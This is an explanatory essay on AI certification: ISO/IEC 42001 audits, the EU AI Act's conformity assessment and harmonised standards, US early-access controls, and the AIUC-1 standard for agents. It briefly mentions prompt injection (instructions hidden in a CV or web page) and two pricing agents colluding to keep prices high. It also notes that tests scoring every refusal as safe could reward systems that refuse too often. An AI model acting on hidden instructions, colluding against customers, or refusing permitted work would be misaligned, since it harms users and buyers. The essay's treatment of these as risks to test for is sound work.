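# Certification of AI systems, and whether standards can enable beneficial behaviour

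## What does it mean to certify an AI system?

Certification of AI is a formal statement, usually by an independent body, that an AI system or the organisation behind it meets written requirements. Other industries have long relied on certification. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021), an early survey of the field, cites the Energy Star label on household appliances, safety marks on electrical goods and ISO 9001, a standard under which companies around the world certify their quality management. The survey covers seven schemes and proposals for AI, several of which had not been implemented. Malta's government had launched an AI certification scheme in 2020 but had not yet received an application. Since then, large AI companies have taken up certification, and governments have begun to write it into law.

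On 13 January 2025 Anthropic (2025), the company that develops the Claude models, announced that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001:2023, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The standard sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation handles its AI. An audit firm, Schellman Compliance, issued the certificate. Anthropic says it has shown that it has a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing risks, with procedures for testing and monitoring, rules on what to tell users, and people responsible for each part. It showed this directly to Schellman, so the "partners and the public" it hoped to reassure are relying on Schellman's judgement.

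### The basic terms

A standard is a document that sets out practices agreed by consensus and is approved by a recognised body. This definition comes from the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), a report by the Certification Working Group, an international group of experts. Standards are usually voluntary, but a law can make one compulsory.

The other terms have official definitions in ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that certifiers share. Conformity assessment is any demonstration that something fulfils stated requirements, and it can end in the finding that it does not. The evidence comes from several kinds of work:

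- Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure. A laboratory might run a chatbot on a thousand fixed questions and count the wrong answers.
- Inspection is an examination of the thing itself, in which professional judgement can play a part. An expert might read through the permissions of an AI system that handles payments and judge whether they are too broad.
- An audit gathers relevant information and evaluates it objectively to determine how far the requirements are fulfilled. An auditor might ask for the risk assessment behind each of a company's last ten releases and check that someone carried it out before the release date.

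Someone then reviews the evidence, decides whether it is enough, and if so issues a statement of conformity. This is called certification when an independent body issues the statement. Accreditation is a similar statement that a certifier or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work.

Every such statement has a scope, the range of things and characteristics it covers. The certifier repeats some of its checks at intervals, called surveillance in the vocabulary, and can suspend or withdraw the statement if the holder no longer meets the requirements. Amazon Web Services obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings, according to Patil in *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*. Buyers may overlook ISO/IEC's caution that a statement of conformity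 does not by itself provide a legal guarantee.

Whether an assessment counts as certification depends partly on who does it. A developer that checks its own system and announces the result has made a declaration, or first-party statement, even if it hired a consultant whose work it controls. A bank that tests a chatbot before buying it carries out a second-party assessment, because it has a user's interest in the outcome. A third party is independent of the provider and has no such interest, and only a third party's statement is certification in the ISO/IEC sense. Others use the term more loosely. Cihon and colleagues use "self-certification" for what ISO/IEC call a declaration. They judged it the easiest arrangement to run but unreliable, because the developer has a conflict of interest and nobody else has to check the system. EU law nonetheless accepts the developer's own assessment for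 many AI systems and requires an outside body to assess others.

### The chain behind a certificate

A buyer who relies on a certificate relies on several organisations at once:

1. ISO and IEC write the standard, through technical committees in which national standards bodies take part.
2. An accreditation body examines the certifiers. In Anthropic's case this was the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) in the United States. Its authority can come from a government, from contracts or simply from the market's acceptance.
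3. The certifier audits the developer and issues the certificate. Schellman is one such firm. Another is BSI, which BSI (2026) described as the first certifier to hold accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 from ANAB and from its British and Dutch counterparts.
4. The developer puts the required procedures in place, assembles the records, submits to the audit and publishes the result.
5. The buyer reads the certificate and decides how much to trust the product.

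Each body in this chain has a narrow responsibility. ANAB has examined Schellman's competence but has not examined Anthropic. Schellman has examined Anthropic against a standard that ISO and IEC wrote, and has no say in whether its requirements are the right ones. The buyer typically sees a summary. For instance, BSI's public record of an information-security certificate held by Microsoft gives the certificate number, its scope, the name of the standard, and its start and expiry dates. Some companies offer more. Microsoft, for example, makes the audit report on its AI assistant, Copilot, available through an online portal. A customer that needs certification for its own use of Copilot can cite Microsoft's certificate but must still engage an assessor to examine its own controls, as Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* explains.

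### Organisations, processes, products and people

A certificate can also apply to a person, a product or a process. A certificate for a person attests to knowledge or skill. The Finnish government's online course *Elements of AI*, one of the schemes that Cihon and colleagues reviewed, gives one to anybody who completes 90 per cent of the exercises and scores at least half marks. A product certificate covers a particular system. In May 2026 Fieldguide (2026), a company that sells software to auditors, announced one for its "Field Agents", which are AI agents (systems that pursue a goal by taking actions, such as calling tools or making purchases). The certificate was based on AIUC-1, a standard that a private company wrote for agents. A process certificate covers a way of working, such as how a laboratory tests its models before release.

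ISO/IEC 42001 is the basis for a management-system certificate, which combines certification of the organisation with certification of the process. A company holds the certificate, and the auditor examines how that company manages its work on AI. Cihon and colleagues found no scheme of this type for AI in 2021, but Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft now hold such certificates.

The Working Group warned that people often mistake management-system certificates for product certificates, although certifiers issue them under different rules (ISO/IEC 17021 for management systems, ISO/IEC 17065 for products). The mistake is easy to make because the scope of a management-system certificate may list products by name. Amazon's lists four AI services. Suprema, a South Korean maker of door-entry systems that recognise faces and fingerprints, obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in July 2026 whose scope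 lists its product lines. The audit behind that certificate concerns the company's governance of its AI and does not measure the performance of any one product, as Lagonsin (2026) explained in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, so a buyer cannot learn from the certificate how often a door opens for the wrong person.

Microsoft's Copilot shows that a certified organisation can ship a system that misbehaves. Copilot works inside Word, Outlook and other office programs, and can read a user's documents and emails. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025) announced the certificate in March 2025. In January 2026 it emerged that a coding error had let Copilot's chat function summarise emails labelled confidential in users' own Sent and Drafts folders, despite policies that companies had set up to prevent this (John, 2026, *A viral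 TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*). Microsoft said that nobody had gained access to information they were not already authorised to see, but that Copilot had not behaved as designed (ITPro, *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*). In March 2026 an outside auditor completed the recertification, recording no non-conformities and suggesting no improvements (Windows Report, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Passes AI Security Audit Again With Zero Issues*).

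The auditor did not necessarily make a mistake. Help Net Security's *Microsoft’s Copilot trust test* lists the areas the audit covers as governance, risk assessment, data management, transparency, human oversight and the management of suppliers. Software faults occur in well-run companies, and a company that notices, logs and repairs a fault may be doing what a management system is for. The harm here was also modest. But a buyer who took the certificate as assurance that Copilot would respect confidentiality labels would have been wrong for some weeks, and the clean result in March would not have corrected that belief.

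### Why sellers want certificates

The economic case for certification starts with information asymmetry, meaning that sellers know more about their products than buyers do. Cihon and colleagues argue that this asymmetry is acute for AI, because the systems are complex and opaque and most users lack the data and expertise to examine them. The asymmetry makes it hard for buyers to identify a good supplier before the purchase (the selection problem) and to check afterwards whether the supplier is keeping to what was agreed (the monitoring problem).

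Certifiers can help reveal qualities of a product that outsiders struggle to see. Cihon and colleagues use the term "credence attributes" for qualities that outsiders can detect only after many observations or at great cost. Bias in a hiring tool is an example, because detecting it requires comparing thousands of rejections and an applicant sees only their own. A certifier can detect such attributes through large-scale testing. "Potemkin attributes", named after the sham villages of Russian legend, are those that outsiders cannot detect at all. One example is whether a developer tested a model thoroughly before releasing it, since the finished model may look the same either way. To check these attributes, a certifier needs access to the company and its records, which is one argument for auditing organisations as well as testing products.

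Certification can keep careful developers in a market where buyers cannot tell careful systems from careless ones. Suppose a careful system is worth 100 to a buyer and costs 80 to build, a careless one is worth 40 and costs 30, and half of the systems on offer are careful. Without certification, buyers will pay at most 70, the average value. That does not cover the careful developers' costs, so they leave the market, and buyers then offer no more than 40 for the careless systems that remain. If a certificate costs 10 and only careful systems can obtain it, a careful developer spends 90 in total and can sell for up to 100, so the sale goes ahead.

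The result depends on how strict the certifier is. If every careless developer also applies and one in five gets through, then two of every twelve certified systems come from careless developers. A certified system is then worth 90 on average, and careful developers only break even. If the certifier is any less strict, careful developers lose money and leave again. They therefore benefit from a certificate that is hard for careless developers to get but not for them.

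Cihon and colleagues call this kind of inaccuracy "symbol-substance decoupling", meaning that the certificate does not match what the holder does. They distinguish it from "means-ends decoupling", in which holders meet the criteria but the criteria fail to serve their purpose. One of their examples is a rule that AI systems must use a certain dataset because it represents different groups of people well. The rule helps until a better dataset appears, and then every system that follows it is worse than it could be. Stricter auditing would not help, because the fault lies in the standard.

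### What the standards are for

The question of what AI standards should aim for troubled the Working Group more than any technical matter. The Schwartz Reisman Institute at the University of Toronto had set up the group with the Responsible AI Institute and the World Economic Forum, and its members came from universities, non-profit organisations, audit firms and technology companies. They described AI certification in 2024 as "almost ready but not running yet". There were already experienced certifiers and a good stock of methods from fields such as safety-critical software. But the standards then in draft described how an organisation should make decisions about AI without specifying whether those decisions should aim at safety, efficiency or profit. The group thought that only governments, not standards committees, have the legitimacy to settle this, and its first recommendation was that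 they do so.

Its second recommendation was that governments and other large purchasers should create demand, for instance by announcing that they will favour certified systems. The third was to complete the groundwork, including joint certificates that would cover both a company's management and a specific product. The last was to research better methods, because AI fits poorly with those developed for certifying manufactured goods. A model changes with each update, gives probabilistic answers, and often contains suppliers' components that nobody downstream can inspect. Until better methods arrive, the group advised certifiers to examine processes, assess likely impacts and keep systems under surveillance.

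Part of this has since happened. Accredited certifiers now issue AI certificates, and companies can have an agent audited as a product. Schellman does both. The aims of certification are still debatable. Preventing harm is one possible aim, but a government might also want AI systems to be useful to people and to deal well with one another when they act for different owners.

Parties with partly different goals cooperate when they act to reach an outcome that is better for each of them. For example, two delivery agents that work for rival firms cooperate when they take turns at a loading bay that both would otherwise block. Collusion is a bad form of cooperation, in which the parties benefit at the expense of outsiders or against the rules they work under. Two pricing agents collude when each keeps its price high on the understanding that the other will too, which makes their customers pay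 more.

A standard could encourage good behaviour by not penalising it. If a test counts every refusal as safe and every exchange with another agent as a risk, developers who want the certificate have a reason to build systems that refuse often and avoid other agents. A standard could also create conditions that reward good behaviour. An agent dealing with a stranger's agent is in much the same position as the buyer of an uncertified system, because it cannot tell whether the other agent will do what it promised. A verified identity, a record of past dealings or an enforceable contract would give the first agent reason to proceed, and would give the other agent's owner something to lose by cheating.

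## What do governments require before an AI system is sold or released?

Governments can require a company to show certain things about an AI system before anyone may buy or use it. The European Union does this through the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and takes effect in stages. A company's duties depend mainly on what its system is for. A company that sells a spam filter has few or none, while one that sells a program for filtering job applicants has many. The United States has no comparable federal law, but in June 2026 its government sought early access to the most capable models, and it made one company withdraw two of them for almost three weeks.

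### A hiring tool under the AI Act

Suppose a small company builds a tool that scores job applications and gives the employer a shortlist. Under the Act, the company is the "provider" and the employer is the "deployer". The provider does most of the work required before a sale. The duties described here will apply to hiring tools from 2 December 2027.

The company first works out which category its tool belongs to. The Act bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems and sets few for most others. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes two routes into the high-risk category. The first is for AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs a third-party assessment under EU safety law, as some medical devices do. The second is for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including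 biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement. The hiring tool is high-risk because recruitment is on that list.

Listed systems can qualify for an exception if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or improve work a person has already finished. A program that only converts CVs to a common format might qualify, but the hiring tool does not, because it evaluates people and influences who gets an interview. A provider that relies on the exception must write down its reasons before the sale, register the system in an EU database and hand over its assessment if a national authority asks. The Commission has released draft guidelines on which systems qualify and how much human oversight affects that, according to *EU AI Act* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox.

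The company must then make sure that the tool meets the requirements in Articles 9 to 15:

- Risk management (Article 9). The company identifies foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. One risk here is that the tool marks down people who took time off to raise children.
- Data (Article 10). The data for training and testing must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the company must look for bias in it. Past decisions from employers who rarely hired women would be a poor basis.
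- Technical documentation (Article 11). The company describes how the tool works and how it tested it, in enough detail for an authority to check.
- Logs (Article 12). The tool records events automatically, so that someone can later trace what happened to an application.
- Instructions (Article 13). Employers receive an account of the tool's purpose, accuracy and known limits.
- Human oversight (Article 14). A recruiter must be able to understand the scores well enough to question them, and must be able to overrule or stop the tool.
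- Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15). An applicant who hides instructions to the AI in white text on a CV should not rise to the top of the list.

None of these articles sets a maximum error rate or a numerical limit on bias. The company chooses its own measures and thresholds and must be able to defend them.

Article 17 also requires a quality management system, which is a set of written procedures for designing and testing the tool, handling data, controlling changes, monitoring the tool after the sale and reporting serious incidents. In July 2026, the EU let all small and medium-sized enterprises use a simplified version that had been open only to the very smallest.

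The next step is the conformity assessment under Article 43. For a hiring tool, the Act prescribes "internal control", which the company carries out itself without any outside party. It verifies that its quality management system satisfies Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. In ISO/IEC's terms, the result is a first-party declaration, not a certification.

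Finally, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the tool (in digital form, for software) and registers it in the EU database. It can then sell the tool anywhere in the EU, but must repeat the assessment if it later modifies the tool substantially. The CE mark, which also appears on toys and kettles, means on a hiring tool that the company itself has judged the tool compliant. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the mark.

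### Which systems need an outside assessor

A notified body is an independent assessor that a national authority has designated for this work. Whether a provider needs one depends on the type of system:

| Type of system | Who carries out the assessment | When the duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and law enforcement | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
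| Biometric systems whose provider fully applies harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometric systems | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices and toys | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| AI in vehicles and machinery | Nobody under the AI Act, because separate laws on those products apply | Set by those laws |

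Who checks a biometric system depends on whether standards are available. A company that sells face recognition may assess itself only if it fully applies European standards that the Commission has endorsed or specifications that it has written. As long as most of these do not exist, the company has to go to a notified body. For the hiring tool, missing standards don't change who does the checking, but they leave the company less sure what it is checking against.

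AI inside a regulated product goes through that product's assessment procedure, with the EU AI Act's requirements added. The EU chose this arrangement so that a maker of medical devices would not face two separate assessments. This procedure does not always require an outside assessor. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act, explains that where product law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised standards instead, the manufacturer keeps that option when the product contains high-risk AI.

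Jacobs and colleagues think this reliance on product law is a mistake. Legislators ranked products by the dangers they knew about, such as a machine crushing a hand, and the AI Act keeps that ranking. An AI component can therefore fall outside the high-risk category because the product containing it seemed harmless, even if the AI adds new dangers. They also doubt that procedures designed for physical goods suit AI. They write in a personal capacity, but all four work for Germany's national accreditation body, which supervises outside assessors, so they may be inclined to value outside assessment. Their argument about classification does not depend on their employer, because it follows from the wording of Article 6, under which AI in a product is high-risk only if the product already needs a third-party assessment.

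The amending regulation introduces codes that specify what each notified body, or assessor, may assess, according to the product, the biometric use and the underlying AI technology. Bodies that already assess products under other EU laws may, under certain conditions, assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for products begin. To continue after that, they will need a designation under the AI Act.

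### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act requires the hiring company to provide for human oversight but does not specify how many applications a recruiter should review or what the screen should show. The EU has written its product laws this way since 1985. The law sets "essential requirements", and standards bodies supply the technical detail in harmonised standards.

The Commission starts by sending a request to the European standards bodies. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, private associations whose members are national bodies such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. They had set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. Its experts draft the standard, the public can comment through the national bodies, and the members vote. The Commission then reviews the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

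Being listed in the Official Journal gives a standard its legal force. If a provider follows a listed standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. Under this "presumption of conformity", the authorities have the burden of disproving conformity, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. The Commission's request to the standards bodies, revised in 2025, limits the presumption to the requirements covered by the standard, or by the part of it that the provider follows. Each listed standard therefore has an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act.

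Following a harmonised standard is voluntary. The hiring company could design its own method and argue that the method satisfies the Act, but it would have to make the whole case itself, perhaps years later and before an authority that disagrees. Most companies are therefore likely to follow the standards where they exist.

The first one is EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The standard requires organisations in any sector that provide AI systems to set up, run, maintain and improve a quality management system, according to the catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's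 *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* lists its main subjects as governance, control over the system's life cycle, documentation, and consistency in developing and maintaining AI. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer association ANEC, which helped to draft the standard, adds that it addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. Companies that already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could not use it to show that they met Article 17 of the AI Act, because the Commission had found that ISO/IEC 42001's concept of risk and overall objective differed too much from the Article's.

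The hiring company can now obtain a presumption of conformity for its procedures under Article 17. It cannot yet obtain one for the tool. The Commission's request covered ten areas, and quality management is only one of them. When CEN and CENELEC published EN 18286, they still had to deliver the standards on the other nine:

- risk management
- the quality and governance of datasets
- logging
- transparency and information for users
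- human oversight
- accuracy
- robustness
- cybersecurity
- conformity assessment

Like ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 covers the company's procedures, not the tool's results. A standard on accuracy or datasets would come closer to addressing whether the tool judges people fairly, which is what an applicant cares about.

The European Commission wants standards to set clear, testable requirements for products as well as good procedures. In February 2025, about a dozen officials checked all the draft standards against a list of criteria. Under these criteria, a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly meet the last criterion, since Article 17 is about the company. The Commission later told the European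 Ombudsman that the officials had found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for AI in products. On 8 July 2026, the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus, which moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

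The legislators postponed the requirements mainly because the standards, the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment were behind schedule. Providers would have had to comply with general requirements without the technical detail, and some would have needed assessors who had not yet been designated. The legislators thought this would have raised costs by more than keeping the original date justified.

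Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications" when harmonised standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, although it was concerned about the delay and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved deficient. Waiting for the committees kept the industry's expertise in the process, but it also meant that late work by a private body delayed the law.

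The postponement has effects that last beyond the new deadline, because the Act exempts systems already on the market by then. If the hiring company sells its first copy in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without a conformity assessment, as long as the design does not change significantly. Providers therefore have a reason to release products before the deadline and to avoid major redesigns after it, even ones that would improve the product. This may matter less for AI than for machines, since developers change AI systems often.

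The same regulation added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Its wording is closer to a test of behaviour than anything in Articles 9 to 15. A provider may not sell a system made for this purpose. It also may not sell a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and it has not put reasonable safeguards in place. The legislators name possible safeguards, including training the system to refuse and filtering its output, and expect providers to show that these prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. They also specify what the ban does not cover, such as medical images, virtual clothes fitting and cartoon figures, so a provider does not have to block every picture of a human body.

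### Who decides what is acceptable?

Suppose the hiring tool shortlists 30 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 equally qualified women. Article 9 requires the company to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but does not define "acceptable". If a harmonised standard defines it, a committee of experts will have decided how much unequal treatment a lawful product may involve.

*Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, argues that legislators and judges, not a private committee, should decide how much bias is too much. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as whether a toy catches fire, and the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights. Bram Vranken, a researcher at the group, told Euronews (2025) that delegating public policymaking on AI to a private body was "deeply problematic".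 The Certification Working Group raised the same question of legitimacy in 2024.

The group also objected to the membership of JTC 21. It found 143 people who described themselves online as involved in the committee. Of these, 54 represented companies and 24 consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. A multinational with offices in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert recalled that people from seven countries raised their hands to voice similar opinions, and turned out to have the same line manager. JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told the group that many participants prefer standards about best practice to enforceable requirements.

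The Commission has given inconsistent answers about who sits on the committee. In early 2025 it acknowledged that industry supplied most of the participants and defended this as a feature of technical work. A year later it cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. Neither the questionnaire nor Corporate Europe Observatory's own count is reliable. Corporate Europe Observatory could count only people who advertised their role. The questionnaire's results are on a platform closed to the public, and some of the independent experts could be the sort of consultants that Corporate Europe Observatory counted as industry. The Commission says it holds no official figures.

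Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the committee's membership is confidential. The European Commission (2025) said that data protection and copyright prevent wide publication of the member lists and minutes, and suggested that anyone interested could apply to join through a national standards body. The lists would be little help anyway, because they show which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them.

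In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The complainants wanted the Commission to apply the rules that govern its own expert groups, which would mean publishing the members' affiliations, the consultants' clients and the minutes. The Ombudsman, Anjinho (2025), opened an inquiry that September. Two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice supported the complaint. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law and expected the Commission to monitor their development in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to finished standards.

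The Commission replied that it does supervise the work. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers without a vote, and it can refuse to list a standard that falls short of the Act. The European Parliament and member states can also object. But the Commission regards drafts and minutes as outside EU law until a standard appears in the Official Journal, and it argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. It also rejected the rules on conflicts of interest for expert groups, arguing that they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. That is a reasonable argument against barring such people from the committee, but not against disclosing who employs them.

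CEN and CENELEC pointed out that their internal regulations forbid circulating working documents but provide for a public enquiry on every draft. They said they had gone further than usual for AI, with a dedicated website and an inclusiveness newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Groups outside industry also have some influence. A European trade union body leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness, and an association of small businesses convenes the working group on risk management and quality management. Such groups receive EU money for standards work, although the Commission concedes that the cost and length of the process still hinder them.

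In April 2026 Anjinho wrote to the Commission that important issues remained. She noted in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the court had not yet ruled on access to agendas, minutes and lists of participants. On 25 November she found no maladministration. She concluded in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and that it is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to press the bodies for greater transparency and suggested ways to do so. Two days later her office announced the outcome in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around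 development of EU standards for AI* (2026), with a headline that stressed this request.

The decision answers the charge that the Commission neglected its duties, but leaves open whether a committee should choose a tolerable level of bias at all. The Commission says it checks that a standard fits the law but may not otherwise interfere with the technical content. When the law requires only an "acceptable" risk, the Commission has little to check against. Yet without a standard, the hiring company sets the threshold itself, in a document that the public will probably never see. A standard at least applies the same threshold to every company that follows it. Legislators could avoid leaving the choice to either a committee or a company by writing the most contested limits into the law.

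### Early access and export controls in the United States

The EU's conformity procedure applies to systems with particular uses, so it does not cover a general-purpose model, such as one that powers a chatbot, merely because it is powerful. Separate duties in the AI Act apply to such models. A voluntary code of practice helps developers meet those duties, but following it does not create a legal presumption that they have complied.

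The US federal government has concentrated on the most capable models. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to them up to 30 days before release, and explicitly did not require licensing. On 12 June the Commerce Department nonetheless used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

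Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, concluded that this amounts to a licensing system in practice (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). A developer that has seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its models may find it hard to refuse a request for early access.

The US government can stop a release within days, whereas the EU has spent years preparing duties that do not yet apply. But certification depends on written requirements, and in early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Without published requirements, developers cannot prepare for the government's review, and customers cannot tell which tests a model has passed.

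## What do voluntary AI certificates attest?

Many companies seek an AI certificate because customers ask for one, not because a law requires it. What the certificate covers depends on the scheme. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an auditor examines how a company manages its AI. Under AIUC-1, the private standard for AI agents that Fieldguide's product met, the assessment covers a particular agent and includes tests of its behaviour.

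### ISO/IEC 42001 and the company

An accredited certifier carries out the ISO/IEC 42001 audit in two stages, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The auditor first reviews the company's documents and the design of its management system, then checks whether the system works in practice. The certificate lasts three years, with a follow-up audit each year.

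If a retailer's AI agent answers customers and pays refunds, the auditor might ask in stage 1 whether the retailer has an AI policy, a person responsible for the agent and a procedure for assessing risks before each release. In stage 2, the auditor might follow one customer's complaint from its arrival to the repair.

The certificate attests that the retailer has a method for finding and correcting problems and that it follows this method. The auditor does not send the agent difficult questions or count how often it invents a returns policy. If the retailer runs such tests, the auditor can ask to see the results, but the retailer chooses the questions and the pass mark.

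This kind of certificate remains useful when a system changes. When the retailer moves its agent to a new model, old test results lose much of their value, but the auditor has already examined the procedure for adopting a new model.

### AIUC-1 and the agent

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched in July 2025 with 15 million dollars from investors. It planned to offer a standard, audits and insurance for AI agents (Goldman (2025), in *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue*). Large firms have since taken up its certificate. KPMG announced that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to have a certified AI capability, and in November 2026 BlackLine, which sells software for companies' finance departments, announced a certificate too (Bramwell (2026), in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*).

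AIUC revises the standard every quarter. It supplied the release of 15 July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, along with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*. That release has 51 requirements in six areas:

- Data and privacy (8 requirements). The company limits what data the agent can reach and keeps each customer's data away from the others.
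- Security (10). The company protects the agent from manipulation, such as instructions hidden in a web page that it reads, and confines it to authorised actions.
- Safety (12). The company prevents harmful output, including offensive content, deception and risky advice, and keeps the agent to its subject. A retailer's agent should not discuss politics.
- Reliability (4). The company stops the agent from inventing facts or misusing its tools.
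- Accountability (15). The company decides who approves changes, keeps logs, plans for failures, checks its suppliers and tells people when they are dealing with an AI.
- Society (2). The company guards against use of the agent in cyberattacks or in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

AIUC lists five of these as optional: flagging risky outputs for human review, monitoring the agent across categories of risk, letting users pause or redirect it, running a quality management system, and documenting the system for outsiders. Within each requirement, the standard separates what a company should do from what it may do. The retailer should cap the number and value of its agent's transactions. It may also require a person to approve sensitive ones, but it can get the certificate without doing so.

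These choices make AIUC-1 looser than the EU AI Act on some points. The Act will require the company with the hiring tool to have human oversight and a quality management system. But the company could get an AIUC-1 certificate without showing its auditor a quality management system or any way for a recruiter to stop the tool.

### The tests

Six of the requirements call for an outside party to test the agent at least every three months. The tests cover:

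- resistance to attack
- harmful output
- output outside the agent's subject
- other serious risks that the company has identified for its own agent
- invented facts
- the use of tools

According to *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from Mindgard, which sells security tests for AI, the library of test scenarios has more than 5,000 entries, many of them variants of the same attack. One variant might put a malicious instruction in the customer's message, and another in a document that the agent opens.

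AIUC uses an unauthorised refund to illustrate how the audit and the tests complement each other. The company seeking certification shows that its agent can call only approved payment tools and that the system limits transactions and records each call. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority, for example by reaching restricted data. The audit can reveal that a limit is missing, and the test can reveal that an existing limit does not work.

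Lenny Zeltser, a security executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that a company can satisfy the safety and society requirements with documents alone. In the July release, this is true of the society requirements, but three safety requirements call for outside tests. The main evidence for the two society requirements is the underlying model's test results from its own developer. If the retailer's agent runs on an OpenAI model, the evidence that it will not help someone build a weapon comes from OpenAI. The retailer may add its own monitoring but does not have to.

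The published requirements set no maximum failure rate for any test. Two certified agents could therefore differ greatly in how often attacks on them succeed, and a buyer who wants to compare them needs the test reports as well as the certificates.

### Who accredits the auditors?

According to AIUC, outside auditors assess the company's controls, while AIUC runs the recurring tests and issues the certificate after reviewing the material. AIUC's account is a better authority than Mindgard's, which makes the auditor responsible for the testing. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* is consistent with AIUC's account, since it offers only an audit of policies, processes and controls.

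Accounts also differ on who accredits these auditors, partly because the same firms hold several accreditations. BSI advertises its AIUC-1 service alongside its three national accreditations, but those are for ISO/IEC 42001. The American accreditation body, ANAB, accredited the accounting firm Sensiba for ISO/IEC 42001 in May 2025. Sensiba announced full accreditation for AIUC-1 separately, in November 2026 (Sensiba (2026)).

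AIUC calls its auditors "AIUC-1-accredited" and refers to a list of them on the standard's own website, but it does not mention any outside accreditation body. Zeltser states that AIUC accredits them itself, and the auditors' own announcements are consistent with this. ANAB and its counterparts have therefore checked that these firms can audit a management system, but buyers have only AIUC's assurance that the firms can audit an agent.

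### What a certificate covers, and for how long

Zeltser points out that the standard does not define "AI agent", so the seller decides which systems to put forward and with what tools and data. The retailer could certify the agent that answers written questions and leave out the one that answers the telephone. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, model versions, tools and data flows the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

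An AIUC-1 certificate lasts 12 months and stays valid only if testing continues at least every three months, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. Mindgard found no published rule on how long a company has to fix the fault after a failed test, or on whether its certificate stays valid in the meantime.

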